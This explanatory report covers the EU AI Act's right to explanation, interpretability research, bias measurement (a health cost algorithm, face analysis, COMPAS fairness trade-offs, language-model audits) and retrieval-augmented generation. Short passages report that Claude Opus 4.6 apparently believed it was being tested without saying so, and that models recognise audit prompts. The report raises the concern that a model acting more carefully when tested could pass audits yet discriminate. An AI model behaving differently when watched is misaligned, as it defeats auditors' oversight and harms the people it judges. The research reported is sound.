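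Article 86 of the EU AI Act adds a right to "clear and meaningful explanations of the role of the AI system" and of the main elements of a decision made with a high-risk system. People can claim it from whoever used the system to make the decision, if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The right covers most of the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, including hiring, education and credit scoring. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, it also applies when a human takes part in the decision, so an employer cannot avoid it by having a manager sign each rejection. It applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right.

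The date Article 86 took effect is not obvious, because the EU amended the Act in July 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved the main rules for Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. It did not mention Article 86, and the law firm Steptoe notes that obligations the amendment does not address keep their dates. Article 86 has therefore applied since 2 August 2026, when the Act became generally applicable according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*.

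Article 86 may have almost nothing to apply to yet, however. The EU postponed several rules, including the one that makes an Annex III system "high-risk". Another clause in the Official Journal of the European Union text exempts operators of high-risk systems already in use before the postponed rules begin, unless the system's design changes significantly after that. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. Read literally, these provisions mean that a person turned down by a bank's existing system in December 2026 can cite Article 86 but probably cannot enforce it, so the GDPR remains the more useful law for them.

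### How far researchers can read a model

A company can explain only as much about its AI system as it can find out. Interpretability research tries to work out what happens inside neural networks, and its largest ambition has been to break a model into understandable parts and describe how they produce its behaviour. This has proved difficult. Anthropic's interpretability team now prioritises more immediate goals. On 3 December, Lindsey announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) that the team is concentrating on work likely to help with AI safety within about 18 months. Google DeepMind's team had already made a similar change, which Nanda, Engels and colleagues described in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025).

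Lindsey also argues for urgency, because people often monitor a model by reading its written reasoning, and this is becoming less informative regardless of whether the written reasons are the real ones. Anthropic found that its Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps. OpenAI reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of its earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

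Turning a model's internal activity into text has worked better. A language model processes text by computing long lists of numbers called activations. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026), Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues trained one copy of a model to describe an activation in words and a second copy to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training therefore favors descriptions that contain enough information to rebuild the activation. The descriptions included details such as a user's gender or occupation when the model could infer them from context. They also revealed cases in which Claude Opus 4.6 appeared to believe it was being tested but did not say so.

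This training doesn't directly reward descriptions for being true, so the two copies could in theory settle on wording that works for rebuilding but misleads a human reader. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore checked their main findings by other methods. Lindsey argues that as written reasoning becomes a less reliable guide, it becomes more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that inspect activations directly.

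Some researchers are more hopeful about understanding the network itself. Many had concluded that single neurons, the small units that make up a network, mix unrelated concepts. The best-known example was a neuron in an early image model that responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that ordinary design problems caused much of this apparent mixing. Almost no neurons in the last layer of that model were easy to interpret, but 99–100% were after improvements to the design, with the same size and training data. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis, and knowing what each neuron responds to is much less than knowing why billions of weights produced one sentence. But if the hypothesis holds, it was premature to call large models opaque in principle.

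Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, found that neurons helped an auditor discover hidden behaviours that further training had put into a model. They also examined several methods that are supposed to make a model forget dangerous knowledge. Most seemed to hide the knowledge without removing it, and someone who looked only at the model's answers could easily have missed this. However, neurons usually detected harmful text less well than programs trained to do so on labelled examples.

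Shone and Dunlap worked on models whose weights anyone can download. An outside auditor can use such tools on a private model only if the company grants access to its internals. The tools address the opacity caused by a model's scale, but applying them to private models still requires a legal or commercial way to overcome secrecy.

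## How bias enters a system and how it is measured

*A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning*, by Suresh and Guttag (2019), opens with two hypothetical engineers. One has built a smile detector that misses more women's smiles than men's. She adds photographs of women until the sexes are equally represented, and the detector gets better at recognizing women's smiles. Her colleague has a program that rates job candidates and seldom rates women as suitable. He also collects more records of women, but the ratings don't improve. The smile detector's training data included too few women, whereas the hiring program had learned from human ratings that were unfair to women, so more of the same ratings could not help. Describing both problems as "biased data" would not identify what each engineer needs to fix.

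### The stages at which bias enters

Some bias exists in the world before anyone records it. In 2018, women ran 5% of Fortune 500 companies. An image search for "CEO" that showed 5% women would match the facts but might still reinforce a stereotype. People cannot settle what the search should show with better data, because they disagree about whether it should reflect current proportions. Google chose to show a higher proportion of women.

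Sampling also leaves gaps in the data. About 45% of the photographs in ImageNet, a widely used training set, came from the United States, 1% from China and 2.1% from India. A program trained on ImageNet was worse at recognizing a bridegroom in pictures from Pakistan or India than in pictures from North America or Western Europe. Even a proportional sample may contain too few examples of a small group to learn from, since a group that makes up 5% of the population would make up only 5% of the sample.

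Developers then choose a target, the quantity that the program will predict. They often have no record of what they care about, so they use a stand-in, such as arrests in place of crimes or painkiller prescriptions in place of pain. The stand-in can be less accurate for some groups than for others, as it was in the hiring program. This happens when police watch one neighbourhood more closely than others, or when doctors undertreat some patients.

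Training can increase bias. A single model may work poorly for everyone if the same disease looks different in women and men. Suresh and Guttag's framework later gained the category of learning bias, which *Bias in Automated Speaker Recognition* (2022) describes as modelling choices that amplify performance gaps. For instance, developers usually train a model to minimize its average error, which can be low even when the model does badly on a small group.

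Testers will miss all of this if their test data have the same gaps as the training data. A program that passes a fair test can still do harm, for example if a judge reads more into a risk score than it can support.

### A health algorithm that predicted cost

US health systems offer extra nursing and appointments to patients with complex needs, and many use commercial algorithms to find those patients. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one such algorithm using the records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital. The hospital automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile of risk for its programme and asked doctors to consider enrolling those above the 55th.

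At the 97th percentile of the score, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8, so Black patients had to be sicker on average to get the same score. Obermeyer and colleagues then simulated a ranking without this gap by replacing healthier White patients just above the cut-off with sicker Black patients just below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the Black share of the automatically identified group from 17.7% to 46.5%.

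The algorithm's bias came from its target, the next year's medical spending. Race was not an input. Among patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, Black patients cost $1,801 less a year on average. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that Black patients faced more barriers to getting care, trusted the health system less or received different treatment from doctors. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995, so an auditor who compared the scores only with later spending would have found almost no bias.

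Obermeyer and colleagues trained new versions on the same patients, again without race, and found that changing the target made a large difference. When the target was total cost, 14.1% of the highest-risk group was Black, compared with 26.7% when it was the number of active chronic conditions. The version trained on chronic conditions predicted spending less well, as its highest-risk group accounted for 12.1% of all costs instead of 16.5%. Doctors' discretion had corrected little, since 19.2% of the patients actually enrolled were Black, against 18.3% in a simulation that picked patients at random from those with similar scores.

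The manufacturer repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million of its own patients and confirmed the bias. By one measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. A new target that combined health with cost cut this excess by 84%, to 7,758. This result came from development work, and the improvements were planned for a later version. Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm* noted that the study named neither the algorithm nor its developer. Press reports soon identified it as Optum's Impact Pro, and New York regulators told Optum's parent company, UnitedHealth, to show that the algorithm did not discriminate or stop using it.

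### Face analysis by skin type and sex

In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) tested three commercial programs that label a face as female or male. Unlike the health study, which needed a hospital's records, this test needed only photographs and access to services anyone could use. People with lighter skin made up 79.6% of one existing test set and 86.2% of another, so a program could fail on darker faces and still score well. Buolamwini and Gebru built a more balanced set from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden, and sorted the faces by a skin-type scale that dermatologists use.

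The programs were right for 87.9% to 93.7% of the faces overall. Their error rates by group were much further apart:

| Program | Darker-skinned women | Darker-skinned men | Lighter-skinned women | Lighter-skinned men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% |

Comparing results by skin type alone would have hidden part of the problem. Face++ did slightly better on darker-skinned men than on any other group, and far worse on darker-skinned women.

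Picture quality could also have explained the pattern, since the European portraits tended to be sharper. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore looked separately at the South African portraits, which had consistent lighting and a wide range of skin types. The pattern held, and Microsoft's program made errors only on darker-skinned women. The researchers could not establish the cause. Skin tone itself might have led to the errors, or the training photographs might have included too few examples of these women's facial features or hairstyles. The companies did not say what photographs they had used.

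Raji and Buolamwini retested the programs in *Actionable Auditing* (2019). The error rate for darker-skinned women had fallen to about 2% for Microsoft, 4% for Face++ and 17% for IBM. Amazon's program, which the original study had not covered, misclassified 31% of these women. This suggests that public criticism influenced the companies it named more than their competitors, although the named companies also knew by then which test to prepare for. In 2022 Microsoft announced that it would withdraw gender classification from its face service.

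### Why the error rates cannot all be equal

The direction of the bias was clear in these two cases. The dispute over COMPAS, the program that predicts reoffending, was harder to settle because each side was right by a reasonable measure. The news organization ProPublica reported in 2016 that among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to get a high-risk rating. Northpointe, the maker of COMPAS, replied that a high-risk rating was about equally reliable for both groups.

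The dispute involves three quantities:

- The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of people who do not reoffend whom the program nevertheless flags as high-risk.
- The false negative rate (FNR) is the share of people who do reoffend whom the program fails to flag.
- The positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of flagged people who do reoffend.

ProPublica compared error rates and Northpointe compared predictive values. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, shows that all three quantities are tied to the base rate *p*, the share of a group that reoffends:

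FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

The formula follows from counting people. In a group of *N* people, *pN* reoffend, and the program correctly flags *pN*(1 − FNR) of them. Correct flags make up a share PPV of all flags, so multiplying their number by (1 − PPV)/PPV gives the number of wrong flags. Dividing that by the (1 − *p*)*N* people who do not reoffend gives the false positive rate.

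Now take two groups of 1,000 people, with a predictive value of 0.8 and a false negative rate of 0.2 in both:

| | Base rate 50% | Base rate 20% |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 500 | 200 |
| Correctly flagged | 400 | 160 |
| Wrongly flagged | 100 | 40 |
| People who do not reoffend | 500 | 800 |
| False positive rate | 20% | 5% |

A flag is equally reliable in the two groups, and the program misses the same share of reoffenders in each. But people who will not reoffend are four times as likely to be wrongly flagged in the group with the higher base rate. Raising the other group's false positive rate to 20% would equalize the error rates, but the program would then wrongly flag 160 people in that group, as many as it flags correctly, so only half of its flags there would be right.

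In the COMPAS data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. If predictive values and false negative rates were equal for both groups, the formula would give Black defendants a false positive rate about 1.6 times that of white defendants. ProPublica found a wider gap, partly because COMPAS had a lower false negative rate for Black defendants.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, prove a similar result for scores that express a probability. Their first condition is that a score is accurate within each group, so that 30% of the people given a score of 30% reoffend. The other two are that the average score is the same across groups for people who reoffend, and also for people who do not. A score can meet all three conditions only if it predicts perfectly or the groups have equal base rates. It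 can nearly meet them only if prediction is nearly perfect or the base rates are nearly equal. The proof does not depend on how the scores are produced, so it also applies to a human judge's estimates.

The mathematics does not determine which measure to relax. Chouldechova shows that when a high-risk rating brings a harsher penalty, people who would not have reoffended are more likely to receive that penalty if their group has the higher false positive rate. That is a strong reason to prioritise equal false positive rates in sentencing. In a programme that offers help, as in the health case, missing a patient who needs it is usually the more serious error.

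The theorem also takes the recorded base rates as given. "Reoffended" in such data usually means that police arrested the person again, so differences in base rates may partly reflect policing. The theorem alone is therefore not enough to defend a company's score, just as predicting costs accurately did not make the health algorithm fair in assessing illness.

### Testing a language model

These measures need a known outcome, such as an arrest or a bill. A language model's advice often has no such outcome, so researchers compare how the model treats people who differ in only one respect. In *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage* (2026), each model first rates the urgency of an emergency case. The testers then add one phrase about the patient, such as their race, insurance or housing, and ask again. They instruct the model to judge by clinical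 severity alone, so any change in the rating is probably due to the added phrase.

Such a test needs a baseline, because a model may change its answer even when the prompt stays the same. Young and Matthews (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, cite a study of six models that changed their decisions in 2.5% to 23.7% of such repeats. If a model changes 12% of its answers on a simple repeat, a 10% change after testers swap the patient's race is no evidence of bias. Testers also have to choose how to signal the group. A model may show less bias than usual when the group is explicitly labelled, while a name can suggest social class as well as race. Young and Matthews therefore used both labels and names, with two names for each group.

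Some question sets test directly for stereotypes. The best known is BBQ, the Bias Benchmark for QA, which Parrish and colleagues published in 2022. A typical item mentions two people from different groups, such as an old man and a young man, and asks which is bad with computers. In one version the text gives no clue, so the right answer is that nobody can tell, and testers count how often the model picks the stereotyped person instead. In another version the text states the answer, and testers check whether the model still answers correctly when the facts go against the stereotype. The models they tested were up to 3.4 percentage points more accurate when the right answer fitted the stereotype. BBQ is cheap to run and easy to score, but a model that avoids stereotypes in multiple-choice questions might still treat people unequally when it sorts job applications.

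In a 2025 *Nature Medicine* paper, Omar and colleagues reported one of the largest paired-prompt tests. They gave nine models 1,000 emergency cases, each in 32 versions with different patient backgrounds but the same clinical facts, and collected more than 1.7 million answers. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* summarizes the results. The models more often recommended urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health assessments for patients described as Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+. They recommended advanced scans more often for patients with high incomes. All nine models showed these patterns, which clinical guidelines did not justify.

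An unnecessary invasive procedure can injure a patient, so more care is not always better. A paired test shows only that the treatment differs, and deciding which patient got the wrong advice takes clinical judgment. Each case was also a single request. According to Mount Sinai's *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?*, the researchers planned to simulate longer clinical conversations next.

More recent tests have found much less bias. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, sent 40,726 requests to five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The requests concerned job applications, credit files and emergency patients, with only the names changed to suggest race and sex. The models rated people one at a time, made yes-or-no decisions and ranked groups of four. None of the 36 planned comparisons showed a statistically significant difference after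 correction for multiple comparisons. Ratings were about 0.05 points higher for Black applicants on a five-point scale. Being first on the list helped a candidate about as much as any demographic difference measured in the study.

A null result is weak evidence if the test could not have found a difference. Vohra and Ravikiran planted artificial disparities in their data and reliably detected the larger ones, but not those as small as the effects in dispute. They could therefore rule out a ranking penalty as large as earlier work had reported in hiring, but not in lending or medical triage.

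Young and Matthews also found no bias in pain care, where doctors have long undertreated minority patients. They tested 17 models, most of them older or smaller than those in Vohra and Ravikiran's study, and none of the 1,386 comparisons in their main panel was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The models' ratings of pain were nearly identical across groups. The evidence on strong painkillers was less precise, and their smaller first study could not exclude differences of about 20 percentage points. The model and settings a hospital might use mattered far more than the patient's group, with the same White male patients receiving the high opioid dose in anywhere from 6% to 93% of responses.

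Developers may have made progress, since earlier researchers found differences by race and gender in GPT-2 and GPT-3 on one of the sets of pain cases that Young and Matthews used. But the two 2026 studies don't show that developers have fixed the problem since 2025, because they left out income, housing and sexuality, which Omar and colleagues varied, and they tested different decisions. The new results are good evidence against large racial differences in the tasks tested. They provide little evidence about how models treat homeless patients, or applicants whose dialect reveals their race when their name does not.

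### What opacity hides and outside tests can find

People who see only their own decision, as CK did, cannot see a pattern across a group. Averages can hide such a pattern even from the system's owner, as the overall accuracy of the face programs did.

Reading a language model's stated reasons may not reveal the pattern either. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, built an automated test for influences that a model leaves out of its written reasoning. Another language model suggests features that might affect decisions on a set of applications. The test flags a feature if a statistical check shows that it changes the decisions and the model's reasons do not mention it. Across seven models and decisions on hiring, loans and university admissions, the test found gender, race, religion and ethnicity, which earlier researchers had identified. It also found influences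 that nobody had listed in advance, such as fluency in Spanish and the formality of the writing. Some of these could be relevant to a job, so a person still has to judge whether each one is unfair.

Neither this test nor the face study required access to a model's weights, but models can detect some outside tests. When Vohra and Ravikiran showed models the earlier test requests and asked what they were for, the models identified the obvious audits almost every time. A model that behaves more carefully when it detects a test could pass an audit and still discriminate in ordinary use. Vohra and Ravikiran therefore also used groups of applicants with different qualifications, which looked less like a test.

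Outside tests may also leave the cause unclear. Obermeyer and colleagues could trace the health algorithm's bias to its prediction target because they had its inputs, its scores, the definition of that target and data on the patients' later health. They did not need to understand every calculation inside the algorithm. An auditor of a private scoring system could learn a great deal from the same kinds of information, but the companies that build and use the system hold most of it.

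## How retrieval grounding works

Retrieval grounding runs a search before a language model writes and puts the passages it finds in the prompt, the text that the model continues. The model's weights can stay the same, so a benefits office can correct a record in the morning and get answers based on the correction that afternoon without retraining the model.

### From records to an answer

Software first cuts each record into passages called chunks. A chunk has to be long enough to make sense by itself and short enough to match a narrow question, as Oche, Folashade and colleagues explain in *A Systematic Review of Key Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG) Systems* (2025). One set-up in *Keyword search is all you need* (2026) uses chunks of 300 tokens with a 20% overlap, so text near a cut appears in two chunks.

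An embedding model then turns each chunk into a vector, which is a list of numbers (1,024 in that set-up). The model is a neural network trained to give similar vectors to texts with similar meanings. A question about "financial earnings" can therefore match a passage about "quarterly revenue", even though the phrases share no words.

When somebody asks a question, the system turns it into a vector too and compares it with the stored ones. The usual measure is cosine similarity:

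cos(q, d) = (q · d) / (‖q‖ × ‖d‖)

Here q is the question's vector and d is a passage's vector. The dot product q · d multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results. Dividing by the lengths of both vectors makes the similarity depend only on the angle between them, so it is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. Weller, Boratko and colleagues note in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval* (2025) that nearly all leading retrieval models use vectors of length 1, so for these models the dot product equals the similarity.

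The system keeps the k passages with the highest similarity, often about five. Some systems fetch more and then re-rank them with a slower model that reads the question and each passage together. The software puts these passages in the prompt, usually with an instruction to answer from them, and the model generates its answer by the same process it would use without them. For citations, developers can number the passages and ask the model to write a number after each statement. They can also have a second program match statements to passages afterwards.

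### Why did the payment change?

Suppose a caseworker at a benefits office asks why a claimant's payment changed. The office has four records. The question and the records each have a vector, with three numbers instead of a thousand to keep the arithmetic short. The question's vector is (0.6, 0.8, 0).

| Record | Content | Vector | Similarity to the question |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Letter saying that the monthly payment will fall in May | (0.8, 0.6, 0) | 0.96 |
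| B | Guidance saying that the office reviews payments every spring | (0, 0.6, 0.8) | 0.48 |
| C | Note that the claimant's new part-time wages now count as income | (0.6, 0, 0.8) | 0.36 |
| D | Note of the claimant's preferred language | (0, 0, 1) | 0 |

All the vectors have length 1, so the similarity for A is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.6 + 0 × 0 = 0.96. If k is 2, the system gives the model A and B. The reason for the change is in C, which is about wages, not payments.

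The model's answer should now be that its records do not give the reason. But A and B together suggest that the review must have caused the change, since the payment fell in May and the office reviews payments in spring. A caseworker could easily believe that and repeat it to the claimant.

Setting k to 3 would have solved the problem here. But in an office with a million records, C might rank 200th, and nobody knows in advance how large k needs to be.

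### The original formula

Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, gave the method its name. They cut Wikipedia into 21 million passages of 100 words and trained the part that encodes questions together with the part that writes answers. Their system had the model read each retrieved passage separately and then averaged the results:

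p(y | x) ≈ Σ p(z | x) × p(y | x, z)

Here x is the question, y is a possible answer, z is a passage, and the sum runs over the top k passages. The first factor is the search's weight for a passage, which is proportional to the exponential of the dot product. The second is the model's probability for the answer given that passage.

In the benefits example, the weights are about 0.62 for A and 0.38 for B. Suppose the model gives "because of the spring review" a probability of 0.2 after reading A and 0.5 after reading B. The answer's overall probability is then 0.62 × 0.2 + 0.38 × 0.5, or about 0.31. Reading C would have made the answer very unlikely, but the sum does not include C.

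Most systems now put all the passages into one prompt instead of computing this average, so the model can combine facts from different passages. They commonly use a model that was not trained together with the search component.

### How current systems search

Many systems also match words. BM25, a standard method, ranks a passage higher the more often it contains the query's words, and gives rare words more weight. A simpler tool, grep, finds every occurrence of a given string of characters. Neither would connect "earnings" with "revenue", but both are good at finding a name or a case number. Hybrid systems merge the results of word matching and vector search.

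Sen, Kasturi and colleagues (2026), in *Is Grep All You Need?*, compared word matching with grep to vector search on 116 questions about long past conversations. When the search results went straight into the prompt, grep gave more accurate answers in every combination of model and surrounding software they tried. The surrounding software mattered about as much as the search method. For example, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 93.1% with grep in one program and 76.7% in another. When the software saved the results to files for the model to open, vector search was more accurate in half of the combinations. These results are a good reason to try word matching, but they don't show that it is better in general.

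The larger change since 2020 is that many models now run the search themselves. Developers call these systems agentic. The model writes a query, reads the results, and then either searches again or answers. In the benefits example, a model that had read A might next search for changes in the claimant's income. If that query had the vector (0.8, 0, 0.6), C would come first with a similarity of 0.96, and A second with 0.64.

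Rashtchian and Juan describe a Google product of this kind in *Unlocking dependable responses with Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform's Agentic RAG* (2026). Their example is a doctor who asks about a patient's medications, diet and allergic reactions after knee surgery. The first search finds the medications and diet. A separate step checks the results, detects that nothing covers allergies, and triggers a new search for "rashes" or "adverse events", which finds the missing notes.

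Searching repeatedly introduces another source of error, because the model can drift from the original question. *Beyond Retrieval Failure* (Wei, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a question about who married the publisher of *The North Star*, an abolitionist newspaper. The publisher was Frederick Douglass, but a system might instead settle on William Cooper Nell, who wrote for the newspaper, and use its remaining searches to look up Nell's marriage.

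Wei and colleagues tested how often this happens, using GPT-4o-mini on 1,000 questions that each need several facts. Their baseline was *A-RAG* (2026), a system that gives a model a word-match tool and a vector tool. It got 551 questions wrong, and in 382 of them it had never retrieved a passage needed for the answer. They then made the model keep a checklist of the unanswered parts of each question, with the same corpus and search tool. Wrong answers with a missing passage fell to 234, so the baseline could have reached many of those passages if it had searched for them.

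But the total number of wrong answers only fell to 533. The model now more often marked part of the question as done too early, or gave up. Some of this shift comes from how Wei and colleagues labelled the errors, because they counted a reasoning error whenever the model marked a part as done too early, even if a passage was also missing. The small fall in the total does not depend on those labels, and it suggests that finding more evidence helps little if the model misjudges when it has enough.

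### Where it can fail

Each step of the process can produce a wrong or unsupported answer:

| Step | What can go wrong | In the benefits example |
|---|---|---|
| Records | The fact is not there | Nobody wrote down the new wages |
| Records | The record is wrong | The wages in C belong to another claimant |
| Search | The search misses the passage | The model gets A and B but not C |
| Evidence | The passages do not answer the question | A shows that the payment fell but not why |
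| Evidence | The passages conflict | Two notes give different reasons |
| Writing | The model goes by what it learned in training | The model has C but gives a more common reason for a cut |
| Citation | The citation points to the wrong passage | The answer gives the right reason but cites B |

A vector search returns its k nearest passages even if the answer is nowhere in the corpus, so a user cannot tell from the results alone whether the answer is missing or the search failed to find it. Chen, Hua and Xiao (2026), in *Relevance Is Not Sufficient Evidence*, contrast vector search with a web cache, which reports a miss when it does not have the requested page.

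Some misses come from the geometry of vectors. Imagine four records whose vectors point north, east, south and west. No question can have north and south as its two nearest records, because any direction that is close to one is far from the other. Weller and colleagues prove a general version of this. If a system must be able to return every possible set of k passages out of n, and separate them clearly from the rest, the vectors need a minimum number of dimensions:

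dimensions ≥ log(number of possible sets) / log(1 + 1/γ)

where 2γ is the required gap in similarity between the passages returned and the others. With a gap of 0.2, a million passages and k = 100, the minimum is 425. With k = 1,000 it is 3,296, while most web-scale search uses fewer than 1,000 dimensions. Few users need every possible combination, so the theorem alone doesn't show that ordinary searches fail. But Weller and colleagues also built a test from sentences as plain as "Jon likes apples", with questions such as who likes apples, and leading embedding models did badly on it.

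A wrong record can lead to an answer that is supported but false, as the made-up hot dog ranking did. Setiawan (2026), in *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*, edited passages to support a wrong answer, for instance by replacing the singer Tami Lynn with Anne Archer. Three small models, told to abstain if the passages were not enough, still answered 41.6% of these questions, and 63% of their answers repeated the planted error. Setiawan counts every such answer as a failure, which is a demanding standard because the passage fully supports "Anne Archer" and a model that doesn't already know the singer has little to check it against. Comparing the answer with the one the model gave without any passages cut the rate to 13.3%, but also threw out many correct answers.

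Models can also answer incorrectly when the prompt contains all the right evidence. *VELD-QA* (2026), a test of questions about long documents, compares models that search for pages with the same models given exactly the right pages. Claude models and GPT-6 Astra scored only 1.9 to 4.2 points lower with search when it found every page needed, but 35 to 39 points lower when it missed one, so search was the main weakness for these models. The older Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro lost about 26 and 20 points even when the search found every page, and in 87% of these errors they cited the correct page but took the wrong value from it.

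It is less clear how often models follow their training instead of the evidence. According to Setiawan's review of earlier work, models tended to answer from their training when researchers crudely swapped a name in a passage, but readily followed passages that contradicted their training if those passages were coherent and convincing. The benefits office would want the model to follow the passage, since its training could not have covered this claimant's wages.

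### When the evidence is not enough

A passage can be relevant without answering the question. *Deeper insights into retrieval augmented generation* (Rashtchian and Juan, 2025) gives the example of a question asking which laboratory's room 404 supposedly gave the "Page Not Found" error its number. A passage about mistyped addresses and deleted pages is on topic but doesn't mention a laboratory, whereas a passage that names CERN answers the question.

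*Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines passages as sufficient if there is a plausible answer to the question given the information in them, and insufficient if that information is incomplete, inconclusive or contradictory. For example, "Ali lives in Paris" is not enough to say which country Ali lives in, because there is a Paris in Texas. Adding that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille makes it enough. The definition does not require the passages to be true, so it can be applied when nobody knows the right answer. By this definition, A and B together are insufficient for the caseworker's question, while A and C together are sufficient.

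Joren and colleagues found that retrieval made models abstain less often. Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined to answer 84.1% of questions without passages and 52% with them. Gemini 1.5 Pro's rate fell from 100% to 18.6%, while GPT-4o's barely changed, from 34.4% to 31.2%. Fewer refusals are welcome when the passages contain the answer, but Rashtchian and Juan report that Gemma, a smaller Google model, answered 10.2% of questions incorrectly with no passages and 66.1% with insufficient ones. Relevant-looking text may make a model overconfident.

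Models also gave correct answers in 35–62% of cases where the passages were insufficient. Some of these were lucky guesses at yes-or-no questions. In others, the model already knew the answer or could fill a gap between the passages. Researchers disagree about whether to count this as success. Joren and colleagues want a model to combine the passages with its own knowledge if the result is right. Chen and colleagues object to crediting a remembered answer as though the evidence had supported it. The first view suits a quiz, but the benefits office needs the second because its files wouldn't show whether a guess about someone's payment was right or wrong.

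Telling a model to abstain helps, but how much depends on the test. Chen and colleagues told 12 small and mid-sized open models to reply "unanswerable" if the documents lacked the answer. Depending on the model, they still answered between 40.0% and 99.3% of the questions with insufficient evidence. Setiawan's small models, given a similar instruction, answered at most 3% when the answer was missing. The results probably differ because Setiawan removed every passage containing the answer, while many of Chen and colleagues' cases keep part of the evidence. In one of their examples, the question is when the director of the film *Parasite* was born, and the passage includes the director's name but no date. The caseworker's model has this kind of partial evidence.

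Mohammadi (2026), in *When the Knowledge Runs Out*, tested how models handle partial evidence, using three-part questions about matters such as visas and university admission. In most cases, the reference material covered only some of the parts. Without instructions about the gaps, Claude Haiku 4.5 filled 71% of them with unsupported claims. It filled none after Mohammadi added one sentence telling it to answer only from the material. The same change reduced Llama 3.1 8B's rate from 90% to 6%. The remaining errors were mostly overstatements, such as turning "most programmes require 6.5" into a requirement of 6.5 for all programmes. This was a pilot with 30 cases, and its short reference texts made the gaps easier to see than they would be in many search results.

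Abstaining too often is also a failure. *RefusalBench* (Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) altered answerable questions and passages so that a model should refuse, for example by giving a company's revenue as both $10 million and $12 million. In the single-document test, GPT-4o failed to refuse in only 4.3% of these cases, but it refused more than 60% of the questions it could have answered. The best model refused for the right reason 73.0% of the time with one document, and the best score with several documents was 47.4%. None of these tests of abstention covers the strongest models of late 2026.

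Another option is to check the evidence before the model writes. Chen and colleagues built a small program that scores whether the passages cover every part of the question and contain an answer. Given a sufficient and an insufficient set of passages, it scored the sufficient one higher 83.7% of the time, against 78.4% for a much larger commercial model and 50% for chance. It takes about 37 milliseconds, so a system could run it on every question and search again when the score is low. At that accuracy, it would still accept some insufficient passages.

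### What the method shows and what it hides

Retrieval grounding can show people the evidence the system gave the model. The caseworker can open A and B and see that neither mentions a reason. This depends on the interface, because a system that displays only the passages it cites hides the others the model received.

The caseworker cannot see C, or why the search ranked it below B. The similarities of 0.36 and 0.48 come from the vectors, and in a real system none of the thousand or so numbers in each vector has a meaning a person could look up. Word matching is easier to follow, since anyone can check which words matched. But even with word matching, commercial software may decide which results reach the model, and Sen and colleagues describe how such products do this as largely opaque to the user.

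The retrieved passages also do not show how the model used them. Lewis and colleagues could partly observe this because one version of their system computed a weight for each passage at each token. When it generated the title *The Sun Also Rises*, a passage that mentioned the novel had a high weight at "Sun", and the weights then evened out across the passages. When they gave the writing model only the opening words of the title, without any passages, it completed the rest from memory. So a model may take the first words of a title from a retrieved passage and the rest from its training.

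### Why it does not carry over to scores and images

Even for text, retrieval mainly supplies missing facts. Li and colleagues separate errors of knowledge from errors of logic, and treat retrieval as a remedy for errors of knowledge. A model could be given the claimant's wages and the correct rule and still calculate the wrong payment.

Scoring and image-classifying systems usually cannot take a retrieved passage as input. For instance, the health algorithm that underrated Black patients' needs took in a fixed set of data about each patient and could not have processed a clinical guideline. A face-analysis program labels a photograph from its pixels, and no corpus contains information about whether the stranger in a new photograph is a woman.

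A language model is a partial exception when its answer is a label. Lewis and colleagues used their system to decide whether Wikipedia supported a statement, refuted it or did not settle it, treating each label as a one-token text. Retrieval suits that task because the label is a judgment about documents. A language model that assesses loan applications could similarly retrieve the lender's rules and cite the one it applied, but whether the applicant will repay would still be a forecast.

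A lender could also put a chatbot in front of an ordinary scoring program. The chatbot could retrieve an applicant's file and quote it accurately, but the scoring program would calculate the score as before.

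## How unsupported claims are counted

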